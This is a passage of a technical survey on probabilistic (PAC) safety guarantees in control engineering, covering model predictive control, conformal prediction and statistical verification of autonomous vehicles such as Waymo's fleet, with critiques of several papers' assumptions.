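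*pacSTL* (Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) uses a reachable tube to calculate a range for a trajectory's robustness. At each time, it finds the smallest and largest margin that any state in the tube could have. It then combines these margins by the rules of signal temporal logic (STL), which take the minimum for "always" and "and" and the maximum for "eventually" and "or". The robustness of any trajectory that stays inside the tube must lie in the resulting interval. An interval above zero means that all such trajectories meet the requirement, and one below zero means that none do. If the interval contains zero, the result is undetermined.

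If the PAC bound covers whole trajectories, the requirement holds with the same ε and δ as the tube. Krasowski and colleagues tested a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables over 20 steps. With 1,500 test runs and δ = 10⁻⁹, the bounds on the probability of leaving the tube at each individual time were between 5.3% and 8.5%. These bounds add up to more than 100%, but the bound for the whole tube was 9.1%, because the same unusual runs tend to leave the tube at several times and the holdout method counts each run once.

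The interval for the quadrotor's requirement was 0.035 to 0.131, so the drone passed. Krasowski and colleagues also measured robustness directly on simulated runs, without a tube. This gave a narrower interval, 0.063 to 0.120, and a limit of 2.2% instead of 9.1%. The direct method took 6.6 seconds, compared with 0.4 for pacSTL, but 6.1 of those seconds went into generating the runs, which an engineer could store and reuse. pacSTL's more lasting advantage is that one tube covers every possible requirement at once, so the engineer can look at the tube, write a new requirement and evaluate it without a union bound.

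The 9.1% limit is also very cautious. None of 150,000 further trajectories had a robustness outside the pacSTL interval, which gives an exact binomial upper bound of about 0.014% on the probability of falling outside it.

Krasowski and colleagues also used pacSTL to monitor a simulated head-on encounter between two ships. The monitor predicts the other ship's motion 2.5 seconds ahead, and each evaluation took 82 milliseconds on average. This is fast enough to use during a voyage because the engineer computes the tube beforehand, and the monitor then shifts and rotates it to match the other ship's position and heading. Positive robustness here means that the ships could collide. The more cautious policy is to turn away as soon as the upper end of the robustness interval is positive, rather than waiting until the whole interval is positive.

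The guarantee assumes that the other ship behaves as it did in the sampled runs, which may not be true if its crew reacts to the evasive turn. It also covers only one prediction at a time. The tube's limit was 4.1%, and the encounters lasted more than 140 steps, so if the monitor makes a new prediction at every step, a union bound over the encounter again exceeds 1. A controller that replans at every step has the same problem.

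## How are PAC bounds used in model predictive control?

In model predictive control (MPC), engineers use PAC bounds to decide how far a plan must stay from a safety limit. The bounds can be computed from sampled disturbances, test runs of a neural network that replaces the planner, or recorded movements of pedestrians. The safety argument also depends on assumptions or proofs about the controller, above all that it will find an acceptable plan at the next step.

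### One planning cycle

Suppose a drone is at a height of 1.6 metres. It should hover at 2.0 metres and must stay below 2.1 metres. Once a second, its controller chooses a change in height u of at most 0.5 metres, and a gust adds a random amount w:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ.

The controller repeats four steps:

1. Measure the current height.
2. Predict the next three heights for any choice of three inputs.
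3. Find the inputs that bring the predicted heights closest to 2.0 metres without breaking the limit.
4. Apply the first input, discard the other two and start again.

A controller that ignores gusts plans to rise by 0.4 metres and then hover, so any upward gust of more than 0.1 metres breaks the limit. A controller can allow for gusts by drawing random sequences of three gusts and looking for a plan that respects the limit under all of them. If the strongest upward gust in the first second of any sequence is 0.15 metres, the first input can be at most 0.35 metres. A second later, the drone may be at 1.9 metres instead of the expected 1.95, and the controller plans again from there with new samples.

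### Sampling disturbances at every step

Calafiore and Fagiano (2013), in *Robust Model Predictive Control via Scenario Optimization*, apply the scenario bound to the whole plan. With m inputs at each of H steps, their optimisation has mH + 2 decision variables. The two extra variables are the worst-case cost and an allowance for breaking the constraints. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁹, the simple scenario bound requires 1,029 gust sequences for the drone's three-step plan and 1,709 for a 20-step plan. These sample sizes do not depend on how many disturbances act on the drone or how they are distributed.

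With confidence 1 − δ, the plan then satisfies all constraints over its whole horizon with probability at least 95%. But the controller applies only the first input before replanning. For the running controller, Calafiore and Fagiano state a 95% probability of satisfying the constraints at each step, from which the union bound gives no useful guarantee over 100 steps.

Their algorithm also keeps the rest of the previous plan unless the new one lowers the worst-case cost by at least a set amount. This helps them prove that the system approaches its target region, but the 95% safety guarantee for an old plan dates from when the controller made it. If the controller tends to keep old plans after unfavourable gusts, the risk given the drone's current state can be higher than 5%.

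Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues (2013), in *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, need far fewer samples because they bound only the next step, and only on average. The constraint on the next state depends on the first input alone. For the drone, a single sampled gust determines it, the one of 0.15 metres, however long the horizon is. If at most ρ of the K scenarios can determine this constraint, the average violation probability at the next step is at most

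ρ/(K + 1).

With ρ = 1, 19 scenarios are enough for an average of 5%.

One test of the method used a simulated system with two state variables, both of which had to stay above a limit at least 90% of the time. Here ρ is 2, so 19 scenarios per step again suffice. Over 10,000 steps, the system broke a limit 9.87% of the time. Earlier scenario methods would have used about 400 scenarios per step and broken a limit about 0.05% of the time, making the controller more cautious than necessary. Drawing 1,295 scenarios and discarding the 100 most restrictive ones reduced the standard deviation of the controller's cost from 0.54 to 0.42, but lowered the average cost by less than 2%.

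The 10% limit applies to the average risk over scenario draws. With 19 scenarios, up to 42% of draws can lead to an input with a risk above 10%, and up to 8% can lead to one with a risk above 20%. But an unlucky draw affects only one input, because the controller draws new scenarios at the next step.

Schildbach and colleagues prove that the expected share of steps that break a limit is at most ε over any number of steps, and that the share itself is at most ε with probability 1 as the number of steps goes to infinity. A version of Hoeffding's inequality for dependent steps gives a finite-sample counterpart to the second result. After 10,000 steps, for example, the share is at most 11.2% with 95% confidence. These guarantees suit their examples, such as a building that may occasionally be too warm or a wind turbine whose blades can tolerate some periods of high stress, but not a drone that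 would be destroyed by its first collision.

### When no acceptable plan exists

A controller is recursively feasible if having a solution now ensures that it will have one at the next step. A PAC bound on the current plan's violation probability does not establish recursive feasibility. For example, if a rare gust lifts the drone to 2.7 metres, no plan can bring it below 2.1 metres in the next second, because it can descend by at most 0.5 metres in that time.

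Schildbach and colleagues assume that a solution exists at every step, which they consider often reasonable in practice, for example in buildings. Calafiore and Fagiano let the controller loosen the constraints by the smallest amount that makes the problem solvable, and penalize this heavily. The controller then always has a plan, but the guarantee applies to the loosened limit. For example, if the strongest sampled gust is 0.2 metres, the drone at 2.7 metres gets a plan for which the guarantee is "below 2.4 metres" at the next step.

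*Scenario-Based Probabilistic Reachable Sets for Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Hewing and Zeilinger, 2020) solves the problem without loosening the limit. Devonport and colleagues cite this paper as their example of PAC analysis in MPC.

The controller plans for an imaginary drone that meets no random gusts, and a fixed feedback rule steers the real drone towards the imaginary one. Each new plan starts where the previous plan put the imaginary drone, rather than at the real drone's measured position, so a gust cannot make the planning problem unsolvable. The controller still uses the measured position to compare the costs of different plans.

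A solution always exists because the controller can reuse its previous plan, dropping the step it has just carried out and adding one at the end. The previous plan had to end in a terminal set, a region where a known control rule can keep the imaginary drone within its limits, so that rule supplies the extra step. The controller may also find a better plan.

The gap between the real and the imaginary drone depends only on the gusts and the feedback rule, because the system is linear and the gusts add to its state. The engineer can therefore simulate the gap many times before the flight, and later plans do not change its distribution. The planner keeps the imaginary drone far enough from each limit to leave room for the gap.

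### The crane experiment

Hewing and Zeilinger tested the controller on a simulated overhead crane that moves a load in strong wind. The crane had to stay within limits on its position and speed, and the load's angle had to stay within 0.08 radians on each side with probability at least 90%. They simulated 10,000 wind sequences of 200 steps each to set the margins, which took a few seconds. For each angle limit they discarded the 820 largest deviations at every step. They discarded none for position and speed. With δ = 10⁻⁷ for each margin, 10,000 further simulations gave these results:

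| Constraint | Guaranteed at each step | Lowest observed rate at any step |
|---|---|---|
| Position and speed | 99.6% | 99.98% |
| Upper angle limit | 90% | 91.2% |
| Lower angle limit | 90% | 94.33% |

The upper angle limit shows how little the PAC guarantee can add to the margin. The simulated wind was normally distributed. If the load's deviations were too, an engineer who knew this would need a margin of 1.28 standard deviations for 90% probability. Discarding 820 of 10,000 samples gives a margin of about 1.39 standard deviations, which is 9% larger. By the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality, an engineer who knew only the mean and variance would need 3 standard deviations to cover every possible distribution.

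However, the paper supports only part of the 2021 argument, which was about unknown functions. Hewing and Zeilinger assume that the linear model is known and only the distribution of the wind is unknown. They use the PAC bound to set the size of the margins, but their proof that a plan always exists relies on the known model.

The guarantee also applies to each time step separately. A 0.4% risk at each of 200 steps adds up to 80%, so the union bound guarantees only a 20% probability that the crane keeps to its position and speed limits throughout the run. The engineer could get a much stronger guarantee from the same data by using 5,000 sequences to choose the shape of the margins at every step, then enlarging them all by a single factor until they contain the other 5,000 sequences completely. With δ = 10⁻⁷, a new sequence would stay inside the margins for all 200 steps with probability at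 least 99.67%. The margins would be larger, however, because they must cover the worst moment of each sequence.

*Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) uses conformal prediction to set the controller's margins. The controller starts each plan from the state predicted by the previous plan. If the first planning problem has a solution, so do all later ones, and the state and input constraints hold jointly over the run with the required probability.

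### A neural network in place of the optimiser

Solving an optimisation problem at every step can take too long for a fast system or a cheap processor. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) train a neural network to imitate the solutions and then test it.

Their example is a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables, temperature and concentration, which the controller regulates through the flow of coolant. They first design an MPC that remains safe if the coolant flow is off by up to 0.0051, about 0.25% of its range. They calculate that an older robust design would tolerate a network error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no training could achieve.

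The network was trained on 1.6 million solved examples and tested on simulated trajectories from random starting states. A trajectory passes if the network stays within the tolerance at every step until the reactor enters a terminal set, where a simple controller takes over and is guaranteed to keep it safe. Each trajectory counts as one sample, so the guarantee needs no union bound over steps and has no time limit.

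Of 34,980 trajectories, 99.87% passed. Hoeffding's inequality then gives 99% confidence that the network keeps the reactor stable and within its limits from at least 99% of starting states. The procedure took about 500 hours on a desktop computer, but the network then computed an input in 3 milliseconds, compared with 0.71 seconds for the optimiser.

Hoeffding's inequality is a poor choice when failures are this rare. The same result corresponds to about 45 failures, and the exact binomial bound then puts the failure rate at no more than 0.18%, instead of 1%. A test of 1,001 trajectories with at most three failures would have been enough to establish a 99% success rate with the same confidence, and a network this accurate would pass that test about 96% of the time. Paccagnan and colleagues also describe the binomial calculation as the tightest way to turn test results into a bound.

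Repeated checks also weaken the procedure's statistical guarantee. If the network fails the check, the engineer may add trajectories or retrain the network, then check again. Each check is another chance to pass by luck, so the engineer should divide δ among the checks. The published result would survive this correction for any realistic number of checks, because the probability of so few failures would be below 10⁻⁹⁰ if the true failure rate were above 1%.

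The engineer could also skip the comparison with the optimiser and check directly whether each simulated trajectory stays within the temperature and concentration limits until it reaches the terminal set. This would be much faster, because each step would need only the network. It would also count trajectories as successes when the network deviates harmlessly from the optimiser. The tolerance would still be useful as a training target, but the guarantee would no longer depend on it.

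### Planning around pedestrians

In traffic, the uncertainty is often about what other people will do. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland et al., 2022) combines MPC with a neural network that predicts where pedestrians will walk. The method compares these predictions with recorded walks and uses conformal prediction to draw a circle around each predicted position. The planner keeps the vehicle a safe distance from every circle.

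One method divides a total violation probability of 5% equally among the T steps of a run. In its first experiment, a robot moved among three simulated pedestrians for 20 steps, or 2.5 seconds, so each step could fail with probability 0.25%. To meet this limit, the method drew circles around the pedestrians' predicted positions, each with a radius equal to the 1,996th smallest of 2,000 calibration errors. In 498 of 500 test cases, the pedestrians stayed inside the circles drawn at the start for the whole run. The guarantee required 95%, or 475 cases.

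Part of this excess comes from the union bound, which counts a pedestrian who leaves several consecutive circles once for each circle. Replanning also made the circles less restrictive, because predictions for the near future are more accurate. The average cost was 367 when the robot replanned at every step and 414 when it followed its first plan to the end.

The second experiment used CARLA, a driving simulator. A car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians, planning five seconds ahead and replanning twice a second. In 100 test runs of 30 seconds each, the car came too close to a pedestrian once.

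Lindemann and colleagues say that this confirms their theorem, but the controller in the experiment departed from the theorem in three ways:

- A 30-second run has 60 steps, but they divided the 5% by 30.
- For each number of steps ahead, they used the smallest radius found at any time in the run.
- They allowed the planner to loosen the distance constraint when it had no other solution.

The paper attributes the first change to the limited number of calibration runs. But 60 steps require only 1,199 runs, and 1,500 were available. With 60 steps, the radius would have been the largest calibration error, so the circles would have been bigger.

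If Lindemann and colleagues fixed the controller before the test, one failure in 100 test runs gives an exact upper bound of 4.7% on the failure probability, with 95% confidence. This is just under the 5% limit, so the test runs support that limit without the conformal theorem.

The theorem also assumes that a plan exists at every step. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs two seconds and 10 metres to stop. The safety proof uses only the circles for the next half-second, so the car can satisfy its constraint now but already be unable to stop in time. Looking five seconds ahead makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. *When Environments Shift*, which extends the method to changes in the environment, also assumes that a plan exists at every step. Lindemann and colleagues also assume that the pedestrians do not react to the car.

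### Dividing the risk over the horizon

The conformal guarantee for pedestrians is an average over calibration sets. Calafiore gives a rule for combining separate margins for each step of a plan into a PAC guarantee for the whole plan. If the margin for step k has accuracy εₖ and confidence 1 − δₖ, the plan's violation probability is at most Σₖ εₖ with confidence at least 1 − Σₖ δₖ. This holds even if the errors at different steps depend on each other, whatever form the dependence takes.

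For a ten-step plan with a total ε of 0.05 and a total δ of 10⁻⁶, an equal split gives each step ε = 0.005 and δ = 10⁻⁷. Setting each margin to the largest calibration error at that step then requires 3,216 calibration runs. If the engineer fixes the relative sizes of the ten margins beforehand and calibrates only a common scaling factor, 270 runs are enough.

In return, separate margins let the engineer accept more risk at distant steps, which the controller will replan before reaching, and less at the next step, which it will carry out. However, this guarantee covers only a single plan, so covering a run of 60 plans requires either another union bound or a guarantee for complete runs.

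### What the limit theorems are for

Asymptotic results also appear in MPC, mostly in claims about performance. *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2013) describes a controller that checks constraints using a fixed model of the system and a deterministic bound on that model's error, but calculates cost using a second model learned from data. If the data are varied enough, the controller converges, as the amount of data grows, to the one that would result from knowing the true system.

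Safety in this design depends on the fixed model and the bound on its error, not on how much the controller has learned. A poor estimate after 50 measurements makes the drone waste energy, but the controller still uses the fixed model to keep it away from the wall. If the error bound is wrong, the convergence theorem does not guarantee that the drone is safe.

Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback*, similarly treat constraint satisfaction and cost separately. The constraints hold with the required probability at every step, even if the disturbances are unbounded and correlated. Another theorem bounds the long-run average cost, and only this theorem requires the disturbances to be i.i.d. with zero mean.

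This division makes sense because engineers often care about average energy use over the long run, which high energy use in the first hour hardly affects. A crash in the first hour matters however well the controller would have performed later. These designs support the claim of Devonport and colleagues that a limit theorem is not enough for safety. But Aswani and colleagues replace the limit theorem with a deterministic bound, not a PAC bound. A deterministic bound is the better choice when the engineer reliably knows how wrong the model can be.

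### Choosing a radius in distributionally robust control

Distributionally robust MPC plans for the worst distribution within a distance r of the sampled one, instead of treating the samples as the true distribution. Engineers must choose between a finite-sample and an asymptotic calculation of r. The distance is often the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If a cost changes by at most L per unit of change in the disturbance, its average under any distribution within r of the sampled one is at most L·r above its average over the samples.

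With a finite sample, one can choose r large enough that the true distribution lies within this distance with probability at least 1 − δ. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2018) derived such a radius. Their result requires a known limit on how heavy the distribution's tails are, so it is not fully distribution-free. With d > 2 random variables, the radius shrinks only as N^(−1/d).

Suppose two gust components act at each of ten steps, giving 20 random variables, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Balls of radius 0.73 around 10,000 samples cover at most half of the 20-dimensional unit cube. At least half of the probability is therefore more than 0.73 from every sample, so the Wasserstein distance is at least 0.36, and so is any valid Wasserstein radius. A million samples would lower this minimum only to 0.29. If the gusts at different steps are independent, the engineer can avoid much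 of the problem by estimating the two-dimensional distribution of a single gust.

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy developed an asymptotic alternative. As the number of samples N goes to infinity, the ball has to contain, with the desired probability, some distribution for which the truly best decision is optimal, but not necessarily the true distribution. The ball's radius shrinks as 1/√N in any dimension, which makes the controller much less cautious, but no theorem establishes the confidence level at 10,000 samples.

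An engineer can also treat the radius r as a tuning parameter and choose it by any method, including the asymptotic formula. They then freeze the controller and get the guarantee by applying the holdout method to complete simulated runs. The resulting bound is valid whatever the value of r. The test also counts runs in which the controller finds no plan, provided the engineer records them as failures.

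## How are PAC bounds used to verify autonomous vehicles?

Engineers can apply a PAC bound to a whole autonomous vehicle, by counting crashes over the miles it drives, or to one part of it, such as its sensors or its braking. A bound on the whole vehicle needs few assumptions, but it takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving to get a useful bound on the rate of deaths. Bounds on the parts need much less data, but engineers then have to make assumptions about how the parts fail together.

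### Miles without a death

In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show that it does no worse. They treat each mile as an independent trial, so the formula for tests without a failure (the zero-failure rule) gives

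n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

for 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries takes only 3.9 million miles.

A fleet that is only slightly safer than human drivers will probably fail this test. Even with half the human death rate, it would complete 275 million miles without a death only 22% of the time. If deaths occur, the exact bound requires more miles:

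| Deaths observed | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 5 | 965 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

Each row assumes that the company fixes the mileage in advance. If it keeps driving until some row is favourable, its probability of error is above 5%.

Kalra and Paddock also estimate how many miles a fleet must drive to show that it is safer than human drivers. If its true death rate is 20% lower, the fleet needs about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement with 95% confidence. The calculation uses a normal approximation. In *Automated Driving System Safety*, Young (2020) criticises such calculations by RAND, Mobileye and Volvo because the approximation is inaccurate for low crash numbers, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes.

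The criticism doesn't apply to the 275 million mile figure, which comes from the exact binomial formula. It applies only weakly to the 11 billion mile figure, because a fleet would have about 99 deaths over that distance, enough for the approximation to be fairly good. An exact Poisson calculation raises the requirement to about 13 billion miles.

### The record of a driverless fleet

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on the same types of road in the same areas. The table gives the crash counts implied by Waymo's published figures, with 95% intervals that use exact Poisson limits and treat the human rate as known.

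| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Waymo computes its own intervals with the exact Poisson method for crash rates and a Clopper–Pearson method for reductions. Exact methods matter most in the last row, where only three crashes were observed. The exact interval for the expected number of crashes is 0.6 to 8.8, while the normal approximation gives −0.4 to 6.4.

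The exact Poisson interval is valid at any mileage but is not fully distribution-free. It assumes that crashes occur independently, which would be wrong if one software fault caused several crashes in one week.

The comparison also depends on the human benchmark. Waymo adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that drivers don't report to the police. An independent study gives some support to the overall result. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

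The average for human drivers includes people in old cars. Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles that also compared its vehicles with drivers of recent models. Waymo's injury claims were 90% lower than for those drivers and 92% lower than for drivers overall.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Even with no fatal crashes, 271.3 million miles would give an upper 95% limit of 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the national rate of 1.09 in 2013. If all three crashes in the last row were fatal, the limit would be 2.9. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets, since it includes motorways and rural roads.

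### What a software update does to the evidence

A binomial or Poisson bound on a vehicle's failure rate applies only to the version of the system that drove the miles used to compute it. After an update, the company has a new system that has not yet driven any miles.

Waymo pools all its software versions, arguing that dividing the miles would leave too little data in each group. The exact interval remains valid for the mileage-weighted average crash rate across versions. But a bad update may barely change that average. For example, if earlier versions drove 250 million miles with 0.01 serious crashes per million, and a new version has five times that rate, we would expect one serious crash in the new version's first 20 million miles. The average rate over all versions would then rise only to 0.013 per million.

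Pooling is more reasonable if the rate stays stable as versions change. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier Waymo study that found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, close to the 82% after 271.3 million. But this stability across past updates does not bound the effect of the next one.

Waymo can test a single version on common outcomes such as injury crashes. At Waymo's current rate, a version would have about 13 injury crashes in 20 million miles, compared with 75 for human drivers, and the lower limit of the exact confidence interval would be a 71% reduction. If the version had no deaths over the same distance, the upper limit on its death rate would still be 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate.

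Evidence from the older version still applies after an update if the engineer can bound the update's effect. Suppose the engineer replays 10 million recorded miles and the new version makes the same decisions as the old one. With 95% confidence, the new version decides differently at most once in 3.3 million miles. If every different decision could kill someone, this bound would still allow 30 additional deaths per 100 million miles. To get a useful bound, the engineer therefore needs some reason to believe that few of the differences are dangerous.

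### Learning a target that moves

Suppose a car learns from experience when it must brake at once and when it can wait. When road conditions change, such as when it rains, the boundary between the two shifts, so older examples may have the wrong label. *Finite sample learning of moving targets* (Vertovec, Margellos and Prandini, 2024) derives a PAC bound for learning under such shifts and demonstrates the method on automatic emergency braking.

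The situations are i.i.d., but the rule that labels them may change after each one. Let μ be the average probability that the labels of earlier examples disagree with the rule for the next one. The learner picks the rule that makes the fewest errors on the recorded labels. If μ is at most μ̄, then with probability at least 1 − δ, its error on the next example is at most

4μ̄ + ε.

The factor of four comes from doubling μ̄ twice. With high probability, at most a fraction 2μ̄ of the recorded labels are out of date, so the current rule is wrong on at most that fraction of the records. The rule the learner chooses makes no more errors on them than the current rule does. The two rules can therefore disagree on at most 4μ̄ of the recorded situations, and the usual VC argument adds ε to this bound for new situations.

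For a class of VC dimension d, Vertovec and colleagues need

(5(4μ̄ + ε)/ε²) · (ln(8/δ) + d ln(40(4μ̄ + ε)/ε²))

samples, which is 15,951 for μ̄ = 0.01, ε = 0.05, δ = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10. They also require a lower limit μ̲ on the amount of change, and at least ln(2/δ)/(2μ̲²) samples. With μ̲ = 0.001, this second condition raises the total to 7.3 million, as if a slower target were harder to learn.

The lower limit is unnecessary. The proof uses it to bound the probability that more than a fraction 2μ of the labels are out of date, where μ is the true average. The rest of the proof requires only that this fraction be at most 2μ̄. A standard Chernoff bound ensures this with 3 ln(2/δ)/μ̄ samples, or 4,353 here, so the original 15,951 are enough.

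The term 4μ̄ does not shrink with more data, and under steady drift it grows because older samples are further out of date. To keep μ̄ at 0.01 over 15,951 samples, the labelling rule can change for only about one situation in 800,000 from each sample to the next. The error is then at most 9%. That bound could help a car adapt its braking to the weather, but it could not be used to certify a death rate.

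### DryVR

Simulation lets engineers test a specific manoeuvre without driving on public roads. Devonport and colleagues cite two papers on successive versions of the DryVR tool. *DRYVR* (Fan, Qi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first version, and the second, from 2018, also synthesises controllers.

They observe that the logic of a driving system is often simple code, while the vehicle's dynamics have hundreds of parameters. DryVR therefore combines a known graph of modes, such as "cruise" and "brake", with a simulator that it treats as a black box. For each mode, it learns how fast trajectories diverge. A discrepancy function bounds the distance between two trajectories after time t by

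c · e^(γt) · (their initial distance).

For example, with c = 1.2 and γ = 0.1 per second, two runs that start half a metre apart are within one metre of each other after five seconds. If a simulated car stops 3 metres short of an obstacle within those five seconds, any run that starts within half a metre of it stops at least 2 metres short.

The verification has five steps:

1. In each mode, simulate trajectories from random starting states.
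2. For pairs of trajectories, plot the logarithm of their distance, relative to their initial distance, against time. Find a straight line above all the points. Its slope is γ and its intercept is ln c.
3. Cover the allowed starting states with small balls, simulate one run from the centre of each, and widen it by the learned bound.
4. Follow the graph of modes, using the states reached in one mode as the starting states of the next.
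5. If a simulated run is unsafe, report it as a counterexample. If only the widened region touches an unsafe state, use smaller balls and repeat.

Fan and colleagues applied DryVR to emergency braking, lane merging, automatic passing, an engine controller and an automatic transmission. DryVR verified each scenario or found a counterexample in a few minutes. It can also reuse results. If one mode graph allows every switching sequence of another, a safety proof for the first also holds for the second. Under a further condition, a proof for one manoeuvre also covers any number of repetitions.

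The PAC guarantee applies to the line in step 2. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) gives the required number of samples as

m ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ).

This formula is the zero-failure rule, which assumes the object was fixed before the test, but DryVR chooses the line's slope and intercept from the same samples. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 93 samples. If a linear program picks the line, so that two samples determine it, the exact scenario bound shows that with 93 samples the probability that the error exceeds ε can be as high as 5%, not 1%. Reducing it to 1% takes 130 samples. If DryVR may use any line above all the points, the VC bound requires about 1,900.

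Fan and colleagues found that 15 to 20 trajectories usually gave a bound that held for nearly 100% of simulations. The PAC theorem guarantees much less, because twenty trajectories form only ten independent pairs, which support an ε of about 39% with 95% confidence. The bounds probably work so well because vehicle dynamics are smooth, so a few trajectories reveal the fastest divergence. An engineer could certify a finished bound by testing it on fresh pairs with the holdout method.

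The verification in steps 3 to 5 is sound only if the discrepancy function is correct, but under the PAC guarantee the function can be wrong for a fraction ε of pairs. To extend the guarantee to the final result, the engineer should sample the pairs that the proof uses, each made up of a ball's centre and a random starting state in that ball. A random run then leaves the verified region with probability at most ε in each mode, and the sum of these limits over the modes bounds the probability for the whole run, by a union bound. This also requires the starting states in each mode to have the distribution that the car produces when it switches into that mode.

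### PAC sensing

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, 2017) proposes formal rules for driving decisions and a statistical test for sensing. Sensing needs its own test because a car that brakes perfectly can still hit a pedestrian its sensors missed. The paper calls a sensing system probably approximately correct if, with high probability, a plan based on its perception is almost as good as one based on the true situation. Under this definition, a position error of 20 centimetres may be harmless for a distant truck but serious for a cyclist alongside.

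This definition covers only the inner layer of a PAC guarantee, the violation probability. Test data add the confidence.

Their target is one fatal error per billion hours, about a thousand times better than human drivers. At 30 miles per hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles. To avoid driving that far, they divide the sensing into three subsystems, based on cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging), and let the car follow the majority. The car then makes a serious mistake only if two subsystems fail together. If each fails with probability p in an hour, the probability of this is at most

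3cp²,

where c is 1 if the failures are independent and larger if they tend to coincide. With c = 1, p can be as high as 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, which takes about 164,000 failure-free hours to establish for each subsystem with 95% confidence. A direct test of the combined system would take 3 billion hours.

The number of test hours saved depends on c. Suppose half of each subsystem's failures happen in dense fog, which is present 1% of the time, and the failures are otherwise independent. Then c is about 25, and each subsystem needs 820,000 failure-free hours. If the shared cause is present only 0.01% of the time, c is about 2,500 and each subsystem needs 8.2 million hours. Rare shared causes are the most harmful because they concentrate the subsystems' failures in the same few hours.

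Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a camera and a lidar would rarely make the same mistake, even in the same weather. In fog, the camera may miss an object, while reflections from droplets make the lidar detect one that isn't there. This argument is plausible for fog, but it doesn't cover a child hidden from every sensor behind a parked van, or a training-data error shared by several subsystems.

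Measuring c directly requires nearly as much driving as the method was supposed to save. If all three subsystems run together for 164,000 hours without a joint failure, the upper 95% limit on joint failures is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, the same as the limit for a single subsystem. The data are therefore compatible with two subsystems that always fail together. Engineers can test the sensors separately in fog, glare and other known conditions, but near-independence in all other conditions is an assumption about engineering and physics.

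### Perception errors on a racing car

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite et al., 2025) bounds the size of perception errors and then works out their effect on the car. It assumes the engineer knows the car's dynamics and controller but not how its neural network will misread the sensor data.

One method records complete trajectories and compares the perception network's estimates with the true state. Conformal prediction uses the differences to set error limits, and a reachability calculation finds every state the car could reach if its perception errors stay within those limits. With probability at least 1 − α, these states include the car's actual state at every time step of the trajectory.

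A single error limit would often be too cautious, because a camera image may blur only at high speed and lidar rays may reflect badly only at certain angles. Geng and colleagues therefore use a genetic algorithm to divide the state space into regions, each with its own limit. The car's possible states may span several regions, so the analysis can split into many branches, and they merge those whose reachable sets overlap.

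The method was tested on a simulated car that must climb a hill using camera images, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar. In both tests, error limits that vary by state gave much smaller reachable sets than limits that vary by time. The racing car's regions were two-dimensional, which brings the method closer to realistic vehicles. As with other conformal methods, the basic guarantee is only for marginal coverage.

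### Simulating rare crashes

The most direct use of a simulator is to run the complete driving system and count crashes. *TeraSim* (2025) did this for the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system. About 6,000 simulated episodes produced 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, more than 2,000 times the human rate of 1.86 per million miles. The simulator supplied the true positions of other road users, so this rate excludes crashes that perception errors would cause.

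Simulation measured this crash rate easily because crashes were common. Showing that a good system matches the human crash rate would take 1.6 million simulated miles without a crash. Showing that it matches the human death rate would take 275 million simulated miles without a death, the same distance as on the road.

Engineers can also measure how close each run came to a crash. *Reliable Controller Synthesis* (Akella, 2023) bounds percentiles of these measurements without assuming a particular distribution. The number of runs required does not depend on how many variables describe the traffic, but the method does not estimate the probability of a crash that never occurred in those runs.

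Importance sampling estimates rare probabilities with far fewer runs. The engineer makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and gives each crash a lower weight to compensate. A crash under conditions x counts as p(x)/q(x), where p is the real density of conditions and q is the sampling density.

Suppose a car leaves its lane if a crosswind from the left exceeds 5 standard deviations, and wind strength is normally distributed. The probability that the car leaves its lane is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Estimating it with a standard error of 10% takes about 350 million runs of ordinary simulation. If the engineer centres the sampled winds on 5 standard deviations instead of zero, 568 runs are enough.

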